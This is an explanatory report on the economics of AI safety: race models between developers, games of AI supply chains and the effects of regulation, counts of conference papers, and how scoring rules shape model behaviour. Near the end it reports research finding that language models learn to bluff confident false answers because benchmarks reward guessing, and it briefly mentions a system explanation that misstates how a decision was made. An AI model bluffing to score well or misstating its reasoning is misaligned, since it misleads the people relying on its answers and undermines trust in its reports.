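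If company A would rush its model out even when certain that company B would test, trust between them makes no difference. Fines, or customers who refuse untested models, could give A a reason to test. Cooperation is also easier between companies that deal with each other repeatedly, since each can retaliate if the other stops cooperating. They can agree on a level of safety and still compete on everything else.

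Agreements within an industry have a mixed record. Askell and colleagues compared the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and has a better reputation. They suggested the nuclear scheme may work better because a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful sanctions. A developer's own pledge to pause has no regulator to monitor or enforce it.

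### An AI race played for money

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behave in a race of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and told each to act as a company developing a technology. Their analysis covered 338 people from 172 pairs. The game builds on earlier models, such as that of *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe development costs more and takes longer.

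In each round, both players chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in the round itself, with 2.4 units to Safe's 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 to 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players shared the prize.

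A player who won or tied then faced a private risk of losing everything they had earned in the race. That risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 90% group who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, did not predict their choices. (Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later.) The rules may partly explain the first result, because taking a little risk was almost as attractive in the 90% group as in the 60% group. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe gets 59 units, including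 half the prize. Choosing Unsafe once wins the whole prize and raises the expected payoff to about 103 units in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group.

The researchers then looked for other patterns. The strongest was among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe. Their odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among players who had just chosen Safe, each step ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead did not reduce the odds of choosing it again.

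Players who finished behind also kept their payments from each round and faced no risk of a setback. A player who was far behind therefore had little to lose by taking risks, whereas a real developer in second place can still harm people and be sued.

A laboratory game can show how people respond to a rival when they know the rules and the payoffs, but not how strongly a company would respond, because companies have boards, customers and regulators, and their failures hurt other people. Every participant in this game also had a rival, so we can't tell whether they would have been more careful alone. A version in which some people developed the technology without a competitor would better test whether competition reduces safety.

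In August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Adding competitors had no consistent effect in races with three to five players. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so their choices are poor evidence of how companies would behave.

### Slowing down when everyone shares the risk

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes his answer, "I think so," and reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. Several papers published in 2026 use economic models to examine whether developers who feel this way would slow down.

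*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three companies.

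In the model, a developer accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe enough. If one rule sets the same pace for everyone, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in cumulative risk is enough to make up for receiving profits a month later. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the risk it creates, which raises the requirement from 0.25 to 0.75 points, and the danger of losing the prize adds another 7.5.

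In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The probability is 53% with two racing developers and 81% with four or five. Under the common rule that would maximise their joint payoff, the three developers would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%. If only one of them slows to that pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve.

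These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability, so the model isn't evidence that real developers race this hard. When Gan starts from 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces the probability to 3.8%. Coordination still helps in that case, but the gap is much smaller.

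Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If every developer in the model raises the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%, because the developers respond by racing faster.

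How developers use extra time matters as much as how much they get. If Gan's common rule may delay them by at most 12 months and safety spending stays at 5%, the probability of catastrophe is still 47%. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), considers a single developer in a similar scenario with the same limit on delay. This developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development while still using spare capacity for safety. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received from AI services over five years.

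That result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. To keep each month's risk below a ceiling close to 1%, the developer has to cut the final model's danger by a factor of 57, which means halving it about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to it, so the work needs at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Gan's model includes the rival only as the reason for the deadline, so it leaves out how the rival would respond.

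### Would a bigger danger make developers stop?

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. If another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3% and carries a 1% risk of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 4%, it prefers to stop only if its rival stops too. Fudenberg and Koh show that the race ends by the time the firms reach this second situation if each can immediately see the other stop and both know that they are rational, because a firm that stops knows its rival will follow.

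Two firms may keep racing until a disaster happens if each takes too long to learn that the other has stopped, or if each thinks the other is probably reckless. Better monitoring usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut precautions. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other. Verifying whether developers have slowed down would therefore help more than publishing how far ahead each one is.

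A second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), has two firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the technology stays within what safety research can handle. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. If the danger from racing is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing forever is not an equilibrium. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Between these limits, the firms might race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research favours the safe pace, but keeping AI models secret makes it harder to sustain, because a firm can build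 a lead before its rival finds out.

A greater danger therefore encourages restraint in both of these models. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. For example, suppose success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, a catastrophe costs each developer 1,000, and whoever deploys first has a 20% chance of causing one. A developer that deploys first can expect 80 − 200 = −120. If its rival would otherwise deploy, holding back is worth −200, so it deploys. Making the catastrophe ten times worse changes the figures to −1,920 and −2,000, but deploying is still better by 80 because the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whichever developer deploys.

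The harm from a catastrophe cancels out only because the rival is certain to deploy with the same risk. If holding back persuaded the rival to hold back too, both would get 0 instead of −120, and a worse catastrophe would strengthen the case for restraint. The disagreement is mainly about whether one developer's caution affects what the others do.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, that developers may race towards a technology with negative expected value once the market exceeds a critical size. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and adding firms moves resources towards speed. But the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that if one firm convincingly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, however, rivals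 barely react to slight restraint by one developer, and they would speed up if the commercial prize were smaller.

### When careless developers lose customers

In most of these models, a developer can't lose customers by being careless. In Gan's model, for instance, developers gain nothing from serving customers during the race. But when an ordinary AI product fails, paying customers see the failure, and competition lets them switch to another developer.

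Suppose 100 banks each bring a developer £200,000 in profit a year, and £1 million of testing would prevent an embarrassing failure. If one developer supplies all 100, perhaps 3 would give up on AI after the failure. The developer would lose £600,000, which is less than the tests cost, so it skips them. If two developers have 50 customers each and a fifth would switch to the rival after a failure, a developer would lose £2 million by skipping the tests, so testing is worth the cost.

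More competition can then weaken the incentive again. With ten developers, each has only 10 customers. Even losing 4 of them would cost a developer £800,000, less than the tests cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports the same effect in research on product safety. When safety research is a fixed cost that companies pay in advance, smaller sales give them less return on it. Reputation can make up for what buyers don't know about a product's safety, but it also becomes less effective as the number of firms grows.

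Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that companies competing to sell products built on one AI model generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. Having fewer accidents lowers a company's costs and helps it win business from rivals. Gan's developers also race to win business from rivals, but they do it by arriving early. Whether competition helps or harms safety therefore depends partly on whether safety or speed brings in more customers. Speed often has the advantage, because buyers often judge AI by what it can do and see little of how it behaves in unusual conditions.

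Tsoy's account covers frequent, limited failures, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and it fits the parts of robustness that paying customers can observe. Harm to people outside the sale, such as applicants wrongly refused a loan by a bank that bought the system, may never lose the provider a contract. Competing providers then gain from releasing quickly without losing business over the error. The same is true if the system's explanation satisfies the bank but misstates how the decision was made.

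The race models apply to harms that are rare, severe and shared by everyone, including the developer's competitors. Customers can't punish a developer after a catastrophe that destroys the market, and even after a smaller disaster, their response may come too late to change how the system was built. Any restraint has to come beforehand, from the developer's own fear of disaster, from rivals who would slow down in return, or from a rule that binds them all.

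## Who invests in safety when one company builds on another's model?

Many AI products combine the work of several companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations. For example, IBM rents OpenAI's models when a client's application needs a larger one, and ByteDance licenses access to them from Microsoft.

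This division of labour creates an incentive problem that the race models leave out. When one company makes a model safer, the other companies in the chain benefit too, so each has a reason to leave the work to someone else. In two recent economic models of a provider and its deployers, the provider may do less safety work than would be best for the companies as a group. Their results differ on whether a weak minimum safety standard can make a product less safe.

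### How companies divide the work

A deployer often adapts a provider's model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the deployer's own data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which the provider keeps the model's internal settings secret, so the deployer uploads its data and the provider fine-tunes the model on its own computers. The deployer pays one fee for the fine-tuning and another that depends on how much its product uses the model.

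Either company can make the product safer. In the loan example, the provider could train its model to ignore instructions hidden in documents, and the bank could test the adapted model on unusual applications. A regulator can also put duties on either company. The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

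### A game with one provider and one deployer

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a game between one provider and one deployer. The game extends the one in their *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), which had no regulator. In the simplest version, safety is the product's only feature. The regulator announces any minimum safety levels, the two companies agree how to split the revenue, the provider builds a model with safety *x*, and the deployer then adds safety *y*.

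Customers pay *r* for each unit of final safety, *x* + *y*. The provider gets a share *δ* of this revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of what it adds, so each improvement costs more than the one before. The payoffs are

provider: *δr*(*x* + *y*) − *c*₀*x*²

deployer: (1 − *δ*)*r*(*x* + *y*) − *c*₁*y*²

Either company can also abandon the product, in which case both get nothing.

The solution starts with the deployer, which moves last. At the margin, each unit of safety earns it (1 − *δ*)*r* and costs it 2*c*₁*y*, so it adds safety until the two are equal, at *y* = (1 − *δ*)*r*/(2*c*₁). This amount doesn't depend on *x*, so the deployer adds as much safety to a safe model as to an unsafe one. The provider can therefore expect each unit it adds to raise final safety by a full unit, and by the same reasoning it chooses *x* = *δr*/(2*c*₀).

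Suppose that *r* is 2, the companies split the revenue equally, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are both 1. Each company then earns 1 per unit of final safety and pays the square of the safety it adds. Each adds 0.5, so final safety is 1.0 and each company's payoff is 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Both companies would be better off if both added more safety. Each ignores the revenue its work brings to the other, so it counts only half the benefit. If each added 1, final safety would be 2 and each would get 2 − 1 = 1. But if the provider added 1 first, the deployer would still add only 0.5. The deployer would then get 1.25 and the provider 0.5, which is less than the provider would get if it also added 0.5.

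### How a weak floor can reduce safety

Now suppose the regulator requires the final product to have a safety of at least 0.9 and makes only the deployer responsible for this. The rule lowers safety from 1.0 to 0.9, even though the product already exceeded the requirement. If the provider adds nothing, the deployer can either add the whole 0.9 itself, for a payoff of 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, or abandon the product, for a payoff of 0, so it adds the 0.9. The provider then gets 0.9, compared with 0.75 before, and therefore prefers to add nothing.

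Without the floor, the same behaviour would have reduced the provider's payoff much more. The deployer would have added its usual 0.5, leaving the provider with a payoff of 0.5.

In this example, any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 has a similar effect. If the floor is below 0.75, the provider does better by continuing to add 0.5. Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever costs take this form and both companies get some of the revenue, some floor below the unregulated level of safety backfires. The range of harmful floors is wider when the provider gets more of the revenue. If it got 10% in this example, only floors between 0.95 and 1.0 would backfire.

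Letting the companies negotiate a new split does not solve the problem. If they know about the 0.9 floor and choose the split that maximises their combined payoff, the provider gets about 89% of the revenue and each company adds 0.45, so final safety is still 0.9. Laufer and colleagues also found backfiring under three other common bargaining rules in their own example.

The effect depends on customers already paying for safety. If nobody would pay for a property and no company would otherwise provide it, a weak floor can't reduce how much of it companies provide. Backfiring is therefore a greater danger for failures that buyers notice, such as bad loan approvals, than for wrongful refusals that cost the buyer little.

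### Floors on both companies

The table below shows the same example under different floors, with revenue always split equally. A floor on the deployer applies to the safety of the final product, including what the provider has already added.

| Floor | Provider adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
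| 0.9 on the deployer | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1.1 on the deployer | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.097 | 0 |
| 0.55 on the provider | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.748 | 0.800 |
| 0.55 on the provider, 1.1 on the deployer | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| 1 on the provider, 2 on the deployer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A floor of 1.1 on the deployer alone raises safety, but the provider does only enough safety work to stop the deployer from abandoning the product. Adding a floor of 0.55 on the provider gives the same final safety and divides the work equally. Each company then gets about 0.80, more than it would without regulation.

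The companies could not reach this result by each promising to add 0.55. Once the provider had done its part, the deployer would get 0.798 by keeping its word and 0.800 by adding only 0.5. That tiny gain is enough to break the agreement, and the provider would end up with slightly less than 0.75. Floors on both companies make the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation, though companies can have other motives, such as burdening smaller rivals.

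Floors can also be too strict. Floors of 1.5 and 3 would leave each company with 0.75, no better off than without regulation. If the floors rose above 2 and 4, both companies would lose money and abandon the product.

Laufer and colleagues then added performance as a second feature and solved 49,686 versions of the game by computer. Safety floors still backfired when they were set just below the safety level reached without regulation and fell mainly on the deployer. When the researchers varied how much it cost to improve safety and performance together, a floor on the deployer alone led the provider to work only on performance and leave safety to the deployer. This would suit a provider whose customers choose models by test scores.

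### When several deployers compete

Tsoy, whose work on competition appeared in the previous section, studies one provider that supplies several competing deployers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each deployer then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add, and finally decides how much to sell. Accidents cost the deployers money through fines and lost reputation, but the provider pays nothing for them directly.

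A deployer's cost per unit sold, before fees, is

*a* + *b*/*N*^*β*

where *N* is the amount of useful safety training data. The term *a* covers production and the accidents that no amount of training would prevent. The second term is the cost of preventable accidents, which falls as *N* rises, but more and more slowly. If *β* is 1, doubling the data halves this cost. Tsoy bases the curve on research into how AI models' errors decline with more data.

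The useful data come from both companies:

*N* = *k* + *n*^*ρ*

Here *k* is the number of examples the deployer adds and *n* is the number the provider used. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because general examples are less useful to a deployer than examples from its own business. If *ρ* is 0.5, 400 of the provider's examples are as useful to a deployer as 20 of its own. But the provider's examples help every deployer.

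Let *A* be the profit a deployer loses when its unit cost rises by 1, and *λ* the cost of one more example. The deployer minimises its losses from accidents plus its spending on data, *Ab*/*N*^*β* + *λk*. It stops when the last example saves exactly what it costs, which happens when *N* reaches a target level

*T* = (*βAb*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

The deployer therefore adds *k* = *T* − *n*^*ρ* examples, or none if the provider has already reached the target.

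For example, let *β* be 1, *Ab* £1 million and *λ* £100. The target is then the square root of 10,000, or 100. If the provider uses 400 examples, worth 20 to each deployer, each deployer adds 80. If the provider uses 1,600, worth 40, each deployer adds 60, and final safety is the same.

### Why the provider may do too little

Each deployer and the provider negotiate over what they gain from a deal, compared with the deployer not using the AI. Tsoy uses a standard bargaining rule, in which they choose the fee that maximises

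(deployer's gain)^(1 − *φ*) × (provider's gain)^*φ*

where *φ* is the provider's bargaining power. If *φ* is 0.5 and the deployer pays a fixed subscription, they split the gain equally. A provider that makes its model safer can therefore charge more, even though it pays nothing for accidents.

However, the fee rises by less than the value of the improvement. Suppose there are ten deployers and each of the provider's examples costs £12.50. Using 1,600 examples instead of 400 would cost the provider £15,000 more. Each deployer could then add 20 fewer examples and save £2,000, or £20,000 in total. But the provider would have spent the money before negotiations began, and the deployers would keep half the saving. Fees would rise by only £10,000, so the provider stops at 400 examples, and the companies together miss out on a net saving of £5,000.

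In this example, the provider's reluctance wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe, because the deployers do the safety work the provider leaves undone. Its reluctance would reduce safety only if it could profitably make the model safer than the deployers' target. That is more likely with many deployers, since the same training then helps more products.

A provider also invests less in safety when deployers pay for each use than when they pay a fixed subscription. A per-use charge raises the deployer's cost of each sale, so the deployer loses business to rivals on top of paying the charge. The provider can then capture less of the value of its safety work.

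### Why deployers may do more than the industry wants

When a deployer wins customers from its rivals by having fewer accidents, those customers are a gain for the deployer but not for the industry as a whole. Tsoy measures how similar the deployers' products are on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten deployers and a similarity of 0.5, a cost reduction is worth four times as much to the deployer that achieves it as to the whole industry, according to Tsoy's formulas. The deployers in the example aim for a safety level of 100, while a level of 50 would maximise the industry's profits.

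Their spending isn't necessarily too high for society, because lower costs also reduce prices, which benefits customers. With this benefit included, the best level is about 97. That figure excludes direct harm to people, such as the loss to a wrongly refused loan applicant. Including such harm would usually justify more safety investment. But if training can prevent few of the harmful accidents, cheaper products could increase the total harm because people would use them more.

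As in the previous section's example of developers selling to 100 banks, adding competitors can also weaken the incentive by reducing each company's sales. If the same market had two deployers instead of ten, each would aim for about 150.

### Floors, fines and subsidies

The next table shows how different policies would change the example with ten deployers.

| Policy | Provider's examples | Their value to each deployer | Each deployer adds | Final safety level |
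|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Floor of 90 on the final product | 400 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Floor of 120 on the final product | 400 | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Floor of 1,600 examples on the provider | 1,600 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Fines that multiply *b* by four | 400 | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Subsidy for half of the deployers' data costs | 100 | 10 | 131 | 141 |
| Subsidy for half of the provider's data costs | 1,600 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

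A safety floor on the final product works only if it is higher than the level deployers would choose anyway. Raising the floor to 120 would cost each deployer another £2,000 in data but save about £1,670 in accident costs. With much stricter floors, each improvement would cost more, and deployers might stop using the AI.

In this example, a minimum requirement on the provider moves work from ten deployers to one provider, which can do it more cheaply, but it doesn't make the products safer. To raise final safety above 100, the regulator would have to require more than 10,000 examples, and a strict enough requirement could make the provider leave the market.

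Fines give deployers a reason to count harm they would otherwise ignore. If deployers bear only a quarter of the harm from preventable accidents, a fine equal to the other three quarters would double their target safety level and halve the number of these accidents per sale. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a related argument about checking AI systems' work. Each deployer pays the full cost of its checks but bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong, and as that part shrinks towards zero, so does the amount of checking.

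In Tsoy's analysis, moving some of the existing fines from deployers to the provider doesn't change safety investment, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees.

Subsidizing one company's safety work can lead another to do less. A subsidy that covers half of the deployers' data costs makes the products safer, but it makes the provider's help less valuable, so the provider cuts its training from 400 examples to 100. Covering half of the provider's costs corrects its underinvestment, but the deployers then do less. The companies' safety work becomes more efficient, but the products don't become safer. Tsoy suggests recovering part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

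A subsidy for computing power is less precise, because companies can use it to improve quality in general. Beijing's city government has committed 100 million yuan a year to such subsidies, according to Qian and colleagues. In their model of one provider and two competing deployers, computing subsidies benefit consumers only when the costs of computing or preparing data are already fairly low, while policies that encourage competition on quality always benefit them. The model doesn't treat safety separately, so it gives no reason to expect that subsidised computing would go towards preventing accidents.

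### Why regulation backfires in only one of the games

The two games give different results because their deployers respond differently when the provider invests less. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the deployer adds 0.5 units of safety however much the provider invests. If the provider stops investing, final safety therefore falls by 0.5 units, and the provider loses its share of the revenue from them. With a floor of 0.9, the deployer must make up most of that fall in safety, so the provider loses little by investing nothing.

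The deployers in Tsoy's analysis keep adding examples until they reach their target of 100, so they already make up the provider's whole shortfall. A floor of 90 requires nothing new of them, so it gives the provider no new way to save money. A floor of 120 requires more of them, but each of the provider's examples still saves the deployers at least as much as before. The provider therefore has no reason to cut back.

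This difference comes mainly from the assumed costs. Laufer and colleagues assume that a deployer's first improvement is cheap even if the model is already very safe, and that customers pay the same for every unit of safety. Tsoy assumes that every training example costs the same and that each prevents fewer accidents than the last. Tsoy's deployer therefore cares about the total amount of safety training, whoever does it.

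Incentives also depend on when the companies agree on payment. In Tsoy's analysis, the provider negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so it gets a lower fee if it has done less. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the companies agree on their shares before the provider starts work, and the provider keeps its share even if it adds nothing.

A weak minimum safety standard is therefore most likely to backfire when a deployer could fix a weakness in the provider's model but would do so only if the law required it. If the deployer would fix it anyway, the standard changes nothing. If the deployer couldn't fix it at a reasonable cost, it would abandon the product, so the provider would have to do more to keep its customer. A regulator might reduce the risk by setting the standard clearly above current practice or by putting duties on both companies.

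### What the games leave out

In both games, a deployer can only maintain or improve the safety of the model it buys, but real deployers can also reduce it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research showing that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its safety training. Deployers may not notice, because they often know little about how the provider built the model. There are few verified cases of serious harm from such changes. Williams and colleagues think this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

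They recommend voluntary guidance for both sides and rules that require providers to reduce the risks from later modifications, for example by limiting which changes deployers can make. They would add direct duties for deployers only where deployers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This puts more of the burden on providers than the games alone would justify, partly because a regulator could inspect a few large providers much more easily than all the companies and individuals who modify their models. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, hosted more than 900,000 of them by early 2025, and many seemed to be modified versions of others.

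Both games assume perfect enforcement, which matters a great deal for weak floors. In Laufer and colleagues' example, a deployer that meets the 0.9 floor on its own gets a payoff of 0.09, but it would get 0.25 if it ignored the rule and added only 0.5. If the provider had relied on the rule and added nothing, the product's safety would then be 0.5, half the level without regulation.

Like the race models, both games use a single measure of safety, so they don't distinguish between robustness, explainability and accountability. A bank can make its product more robust by testing it on more loan applications, but it may be unable to explain a decision properly without access to the provider's model. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) proved that when each company explains only its own part of a system and passes the explanation to the next, errors in these explanations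 can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

They then simulated chains of small neural networks. For each decision, they compared two explanations, one made with access to the whole system and one assembled from the companies' separate explanations. The two differed more as chains became longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. People following the assembled explanations would also tend to change more about themselves than they needed to for a different decision. A bank could, for example, tell a loan applicant to earn £50,000 when £45,000 would have been enough. The bank could not fully correct this through extra effort of its own, so its suppliers would also need a reason to provide accurate explanations.

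The choice of supplier could also affect safety. Tsoy argues that if switching is costly, adding competing providers would lower their fees without changing how much they invest in safety. The argument leaves out the pressure to release first. Deployers that switched to a freely downloadable model with no extra safety training would lose the benefit of the provider's safety work, and the final product would generally be less safe. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar game to study how legal exemptions for open-source models affect what providers release and how much deployers adapt those models.

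Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. Laufer and colleagues combine all harms into one safety score, so their game can't show whether companies would prevent a rare disaster as readily as an everyday mistake. Neither paper tests its predictions against what companies do. Researchers could test them after a new safety rule for deployers takes effect, by comparing providers' safety work on models the rule covers with their work on similar models it doesn't. It would support Laufer and colleagues if providers cut back and products that had exceeded the rule's minimum fell to it, and favour Tsoy if those products stayed as safe as before.

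## What do publication, benchmarks and funding reward?

Researchers produce many of the methods that providers could use to make models more robust or easier to explain. Their rewards include accepted papers, citations, high scores on well-known tests, and grants. These rewards now go to safety research more often than they did a few years ago, and to interpretability most of all. But most tests of AI models still favour a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty, and few published papers study how AI systems behave once people are using them.

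### Safety's share of conference papers

Having a paper accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading annual machine learning conferences, can help a researcher get a job or a promotion. A 2026 count found that 2,328 of the 55,794 papers accepted at the three conferences since 2019 were about AI safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979). The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year.

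The safety papers are spread unevenly across the three properties:

| Area | Safety papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training (teaching models to behave as intended) | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting deliberate attacks) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 12% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1% |

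Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Policy and governance, the area closest to accountability, is small, perhaps because these are technical conferences and people who study accountability often publish in law or social science journals.

To produce the count, a language model sorted papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class covers the most advanced models and the danger that AI systems will pursue unintended goals. The other classes are truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. A study of a chatbot's internal workings would therefore probably count as safety, but a post-hoc method for explaining loan decisions probably would not. The 8.3% leaves out much of the research on robustness and explainability, and the boundaries between the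 classes are fuzzy.

An older and much-quoted figure is that safety makes up only 2% of AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reports that it came from Georgetown University, whose researchers used a database of 260 million scholarly articles rather than three selective conferences. They also defined safety more broadly, and their detailed figures cover 2017 to 2022, mostly before ChatGPT, so the difference between 2% and 8.3% doesn't measure growth. The Georgetown study did find that the number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022.

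These counts vary enormously with the definition of safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, the Georgetown group behind the 2% figure, lists 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one US author. It puts them at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The conference count for the same years was 585. In another Georgetown project, the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) grouped papers that cite one another, then looked for groups working on robustness, interpretability or reward learning (teaching a system what people want it to do).

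The growth in conference papers on safety shows that researchers can now build a career on the subject, but not that reviewers prefer it. If researchers submitted 100 safety papers one year and 4,000 a few years later, and reviewers accepted a quarter each time, the number of accepted papers would rise from 25 to 1,000 with no change in a safety paper's chance of acceptance. Overall acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30% over the period, but only a separate rate for safety papers would show whether reviewers have come to favour them.

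### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers advertise high scores and buyers use scores to compare models, so developers have a reason to build models that score well under the rule.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who bluff in an exam when they don't know the answer. Some false answers are hard to avoid in the first stage of training, when the model learns patterns from a huge body of text, because facts such as people's birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give no credit for that.

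For example, suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess is worth 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" is worth nothing, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the model should decline to answer.

More generally, if the model's chance of being right is *p* and a wrong answer costs *c* points, a guess is worth

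*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). An examiner who wants models to answer only when they are more than *t* confident should therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. Accuracy-only scoring sets both the threshold and the penalty to zero.

A scoring rule can also change which model looks better. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 12 right and 28 wrong. The second model wins on accuracy, 72 to 60, but loses 44 to 60 if each wrong answer loses a point. This matters to the bank in the loan example because a model that flags uncertain cases can pass the fruit picker's application to a loan officer, while a model trained to guess will produce an answer anyway.

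Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that more tests for false answers will help much, because a developer that improves on one by making its model more cautious will lose points on all the benchmarks that reward guessing. They recommend changing the main benchmarks instead, so that the instructions to each question state a confidence threshold and the matching penalty for wrong answers. Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Stating the threshold and penalty lets a model adjust its caution, since the best balance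 between accuracy and errors depends on the penalty.

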